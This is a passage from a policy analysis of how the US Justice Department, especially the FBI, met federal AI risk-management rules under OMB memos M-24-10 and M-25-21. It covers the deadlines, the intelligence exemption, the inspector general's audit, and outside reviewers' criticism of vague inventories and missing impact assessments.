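Extensions covered about 91% of the 227 uses at other agencies, so DOJ was not unusual in expecting to need them. But the other agencies had completed most of their impact assessments by then, which suggests that many needed more time only for some of the safeguards. Independent evaluation was among the safeguards they cited most often. DOJ planned to leave many of its impact assessments until 2025, so it was probably further behind.

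### How the intelligence exemption affected the FBI

Young excluded "elements of the Intelligence Community" from M-24-10's minimum practices, using the definition in 50 U.S.C. § 3003. That definition covers the intelligence elements of the FBI and the DEA, not the whole of either agency. An FBI unit investigating a bank robbery therefore had to follow the practices. OMB encouraged the bureau's intelligence elements to follow them but did not require it.

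The rules are harder to apply to shared systems. If an intelligence unit and criminal investigators used the same face-matching tool, the most natural reading is that the investigators' use still needed safeguards, because the inventory and the minimum practices applied to particular uses of AI, and a single product could have several. But the memo excluded any AI that formed part of a national security system, whichever unit used it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the FBI had applied these rules correctly.

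DOJ did not treat the whole FBI as exempt. It gave the bureau a seat on the Emerging Technology Board (ETB) and included 19 FBI entries in the 2024 inventory.

AI uses exempt from M-24-10 could still fall under other rules. DOJ said the ETB and the CAIO were also responsible for carrying out a separate presidential memorandum on AI in national security. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 set further requirements for intelligence agencies' AI. DOJ OIG, the department's inspector general, checked the FBI and the DEA's national security intelligence office against 15 of that act's provisions, as of September 2024. Because the audit covered different rules, its results are not evidence of compliance with M-24-10.

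### The 2026 deadline

When OMB rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025, any extensions it had granted could have lasted almost eight more months. M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put safeguards on high-impact AI or stop using it. That was 16 months after the original deadline and four months after the latest date an extension could have allowed.

The new safeguards were similar to the old ones. The new ones included testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Much of the work DOJ had planned for 2024 and 2025 would therefore have counted toward the new requirements.

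The department's 2025 inventory, published about two months before the deadline, showed that much of this work was unfinished. The FBI listed nine high-impact uses, including tools for matching biometric data, translating languages and tracking vehicles. None had a completed impact assessment, according to Hansen's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, and work on fail-safes and continuous monitoring was still in progress. Other components with high-impact uses also reported that they were still working on all the required safeguards.

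FedScoop reported that all nine of the FBI's systems were already in operation and that outside vendors had built eight of them. The bureau did not name the vendors. Some of the systems may have been new in 2025 and therefore not part of the 2024 plan, but DOJ had intended to finish impact assessments for all its rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses that year.

The inventory entries seem to have recorded that work was under way without describing it. FedScoop found no further details on risk management for the FBI's new projects that used facial matches and other data to generate leads, although four of them were already in use. The Marshals Service left every risk management field blank for Amazon Rekognition, but that is easier to defend because the agency had not yet started using the software.

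The FBI's lack of completed impact assessments also seems at odds with the risk assessments it gave GAO in June 2025. The two are compatible if the earlier risk assessments covered different systems or fell short of what OMB required.

After April 3, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. DOJ did not respond and had not posted an updated inventory. Neither had the Departments of Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

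Despite its silence, DOJ may have finished the work by the deadline without publishing the results, or stopped using some of the systems. It could also have waived some requirements, since M-25-21 still allowed waivers for requirements that would unacceptably impede critical operations. But agencies had to report waivers publicly, and it is unclear who at DOJ would have approved them. The department was advertising for a new CAIO seven weeks after the deadline.

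## How outside reviewers judged the department's compliance

None of the main outside reviews tested whether DOJ's AI systems met M-24-10's minimum practices. Researchers at Stanford and a privacy group read agencies' published plans. The department's inspector general criticized DOJ for lacking a recent AI strategy and audited its intelligence work under a different law. In January 2026, policy analysts searched DOJ's 2025 inventory for evidence of safeguards and found very little.

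### A late plan and an unusual appointment

The broadest review, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), covered 266 federal agencies. It examined whether agencies had named a CAIO, published a compliance plan and asked Congress to fund the work. Most of the researchers were at Stanford University, and one worked at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate. They relied on public information up to October 20, 2024, and on anonymous interviews with several CAIOs.

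All 24 agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, which covers the largest agencies, had published plans by the researchers' cutoff date, but DOJ and four others missed the September 24 deadline. The other four were the Departments of Education and Commerce, the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration. The day after the deadline, DOJ said its plan would appear soon, according to FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*. The plan is dated October and was online by October 20, so it was between one and four weeks late. The delay probably did little harm, but DOJ also missed the December deadline for its inventory.

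Mayer was the only one of the 80 publicly named CAIOs hired from outside government, although the researchers looked only at each official's previous job and so did not count his earlier government work. He was also the only one with both a doctorate in computer science and a law degree. Seventy-one of the 80 had taken on the role in addition to another senior job, often chief information officer. Mayer also held two posts, but both were new and dealt with technology.

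DOJ therefore had more specialized leadership than most agencies. Wang and colleagues warned, however, that creating CAIO posts without planning, staff and infrastructure "may be a hollow exercise". Outside the Defense Department, agencies asked for an average of only $270,000 to support their CAIOs' offices.

The researchers also scored 42 compliance plans on 58 questions, such as whether an agency had described how it would end a noncompliant use of AI. An agency could earn credit for describing a process it had not yet set up. The researchers acknowledged that they were mainly measuring formal compliance and could not assess whether the arrangements worked.

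The reviewers found that only 15 of the 42 agencies had a procedure for handling AI uses that they might leave off the public inventory, and DOJ's plan included one. But 25 agencies had already developed internal guidance on generative AI, while DOJ was still preparing to issue guidance on the technology's cybersecurity risks.

### A privacy group's criticisms and the text of DOJ's plan

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, was much harsher. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, reviewed 31 plans for EPIC and praised agencies only because many had adopted a voluntary NIST framework for managing AI risks. DOJ's plan did not mention that framework.

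The review included DOJ's plan, but all its examples came from other agencies. Its four criticisms fit DOJ to different degrees:

| EPIC's criticism | Where DOJ's plan is specific | Where DOJ only makes promises |
|---|---|---|
| Plans are vague and detached from real uses of AI | Steps for classifying uses and stopping noncompliant ones; target years for assessments and testing | Guidance on classification; policies for particular uses |
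| Inventories lack useful detail | A standard template, a central database and a check against other records | Publishing how particular uses meet the minimum practices |
| Plans depend on other documents, some of them not public | Most of the decision process is in the plan itself | A final facial recognition policy; full documentation of risk management |
| Agencies want staff to develop AI more than staff to oversee it | A technology team under the CAIO; a Civil Rights Division technologist working on AI bias | New hiring powers; a survey of technical skills |

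The first criticism is partly fair when applied to DOJ. Tobin-Miyaji faulted the Department of Energy for not explaining what it would do if a use failed to comply. DOJ did explain that its CAIO would suspend or end the use. But DOJ discussed only one policing technology, facial recognition, and did not mention license plate readers or the tools that prisons use to predict behavior. In its plan, DOJ specified who would decide whether a tool was acceptable but not how accurate the tool would have to be.

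The complaint about inventories relied on older lists because the 2024 ones were not due until December. EPIC had wanted OMB to require each entry to include the system's limitations, its data inputs, all test results and any completed incident reports. DOJ made a similar promise in its plan, saying it would publish documentation of the safeguards for particular uses "to the greatest extent possible". Three months later, it released its inventory with a note that information on risk mitigation would follow.

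EPIC's third complaint was that readers had to piece together an agency's policy from several documents. Homeland Security's 13-page plan, for example, relied on another 41 pages of policies. DOJ's plan is about nine pages long and can mostly be understood without other documents, but several of the documents it mentions did not exist yet. It also mentions the interim facial recognition policy without describing that policy's rules.

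The criticism about staffing fits DOJ least well, because Mayer's team worked on governance from the start. Still, it is unclear how many people were available to check the department's own AI. The Civil Rights Division's technologist and the Antitrust Division's data scientists may have spent much of their time on AI used by others, since both divisions enforce the law against outside organizations.

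### The missing AI strategy

On November 25, 2024, DOJ OIG (2024) included emerging technology in its yearly report on the department's biggest challenges. It noted that DOJ's latest public AI strategy dated from 2020 and warned that the department "cannot afford to be reactive" to AI's risks. It also acknowledged some progress. A 2022 internal review had found that components were not coordinating their work on new technology and recommended a permanent body to coordinate it, and DOJ created the ETB in December 2023.

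A department spokesperson responded that the strategy required by M-24-10 was not due until March 2025, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy*. That was correct, so the missing strategy did not breach the memo. But the response only partly addressed the inspector general's broader point about management. The department's 2020 strategy predated the wide use of generative AI, and in April 2026 DOJ was still working on a new one.

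### The audit of the FBI and the DEA's intelligence office

The inspector general looked more closely at the department's AI the following month. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered the FBI and the DEA's Office of National Security Intelligence, a small unit with one AI tool. The auditors interviewed Mayer and staff at both agencies.

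The auditors were applying the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, not M-24-10. The relevant part of that law was meant to speed up the use of AI in intelligence work, so the auditors recommended that the FBI and the DEA look for more ways to use it. Of the law's 15 provisions, ten depended on action by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI had met three of the other five, and the DEA's office had met four. Both were more than a year late with a required report to Congress on their AI work.

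#### Governance at the FBI

The auditors credited the FBI with "important initial steps", including setting up an AI Ethics Council in 2021. Under FBI policy, a team planning to use AI must send the council a form describing the purpose, expected benefits, risks, privacy issues and plans for monitoring. The council meets with the team and then votes. If the team can't show that the use meets the ethical requirements, it must revise its plan or abandon it.

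But in 2024 the FBI paused these reviews except in urgent cases, partly because M-24-10 had introduced new requirements. It planned to restart them in January 2025, a month after the memo's deadline for safeguards. The council had approved 20 uses since January 2022, after an average wait of 40 days. By July 2024, another 17 were pending and had waited an average of 173 days. The council had approved only one use that year.

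The memo, which was meant to strengthen safeguards, had therefore helped to interrupt an existing one, at least for a time. The pause may only have delayed new tools without putting anyone at greater risk, because the FBI required teams to go to the council at the planning stage. The auditors did not report whether any of the 17 were already in use.

The FBI's inventory work was also behind M-24-10's schedule. The bureau searched for computer vision tools in March 2024 and for other AI in August, but did not send OMB's detailed questionnaire to the people responsible for those systems until November, after the deadline for requesting extensions.

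FBI officials also told the auditors that the whole bureau belongs to the Intelligence Community, but M-24-10 exempted only the FBI's intelligence elements. Still, the bureau does not seem to have claimed a blanket exemption. It said its AI policies applied to all its uses of AI and cited M-24-10 as one reason for pausing its ethics reviews.

#### Staffing

Mayer told the auditors that hiring and keeping technical staff was the department's biggest challenge in adopting AI. He was talking about the whole department, although FedScoop's *FBI’s AI efforts face funding and workforce barriers, OIG finds* presents the remark as a comment on the FBI. He said the department paid far less than similar private jobs. Lawyers might accept lower pay for experience they could get only in government, he said, but everyday IT work did not offer that incentive.

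He also said that DOJ had not used its existing legal powers to attract technical staff. Other agencies, for example, had set up separate pay scales for cybersecurity jobs. In its compliance plan, DOJ blamed its shortage of AI staff partly on its "current hiring authorities", but it could apparently have solved some of the problem itself, although higher salaries would still have needed funding.

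Some qualified applicants to the FBI failed background checks, and staff who were not agents had fewer chances of promotion. The bureau also lacked a research and development budget, so it was hard to justify paying to test unproven tools.

#### Vendors' secrecy

FBI staff said that most commercial AI products came with too little information about their components. Few vendors supplied a list of their software's components, and without one, a vendor could add AI to a product without the bureau knowing. Employees might then use AI that the FBI had never reviewed. An FBI official was also concerned that vendors did not have to get independent tests of their models' accuracy.

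Biometric Update linked this problem to the FBI's reliance on outside vendors for its high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory. But secrecy better explains why a tool is missing from the inventory than why nobody has tested a known tool. Both M-24-10 and its replacement allowed agencies to test a product without seeing its code, and the FBI was already working with NIST to test the accuracy of some facial recognition systems.

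### Vague entries and missing risk reports

GAO and NAIAC had judged DOJ's inventories before M-24-10. The most direct criticism of the department's record under the memo came in January 2026 from Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who complained that DOJ had gone a second year without reporting on safeguards. Anex-Ries also told FedScoop that DOJ was less transparent than even Homeland Security, which has a reputation for secrecy.

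Only the first of those two years fell under M-24-10. The criticism is well founded for that year, because OMB had told agencies to report on specific safeguards and DOJ had put off publishing the information. It is slightly too strong for the second year, because some components reported that their assessments were unfinished, as FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* noted.

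Other analysts had trouble understanding what the FBI's tools did. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, criticized vague descriptions such as "search tool" and "data outlier detection". The second phrase could describe software that finds accounting errors or software that picks out people to investigate, and the two would need very different safeguards. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was extremely difficult to tell how good the tools were or who was auditing them.

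Some objections went beyond compliance. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that tools for predicting crime can become biased by learning from factors that correlate with characteristics such as race. M-24-10 required agencies to check for this, so good test results could address part of the objection. But Hoffman-Andrews also rejected any use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

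### The department's explanations

DOJ did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment on the 2025 inventory, but in earlier documents it had given several explanations for its limited progress and disclosure.

One explanation was a lack of resources. This is believable for impact assessments and real-world tests, which need skilled staff, and Mayer's comments to the auditors support it. It is less convincing as a reason for not publishing the results, because once a component knew whether it had tested a tool, reporting a yes or no would have taken little effort.

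On its 2024 inventory page, the Department of Justice also wrote that evaluations of whether a use affected rights or safety would continue "on a rolling basis". These decisions could change as the tools and policies changed, and M-24-10 expected agencies to revisit them. But this doesn't explain why the department left out information about the safeguards for uses it had already classified.

The department's need to protect sensitive law enforcement information is a stronger argument for withholding material, especially test results that could help suspects avoid detection. But it is hard to see how criminals would benefit from knowing that DOJ had completed an impact assessment. The department itself preferred partial release, so it could have published at least the status of each safeguard.
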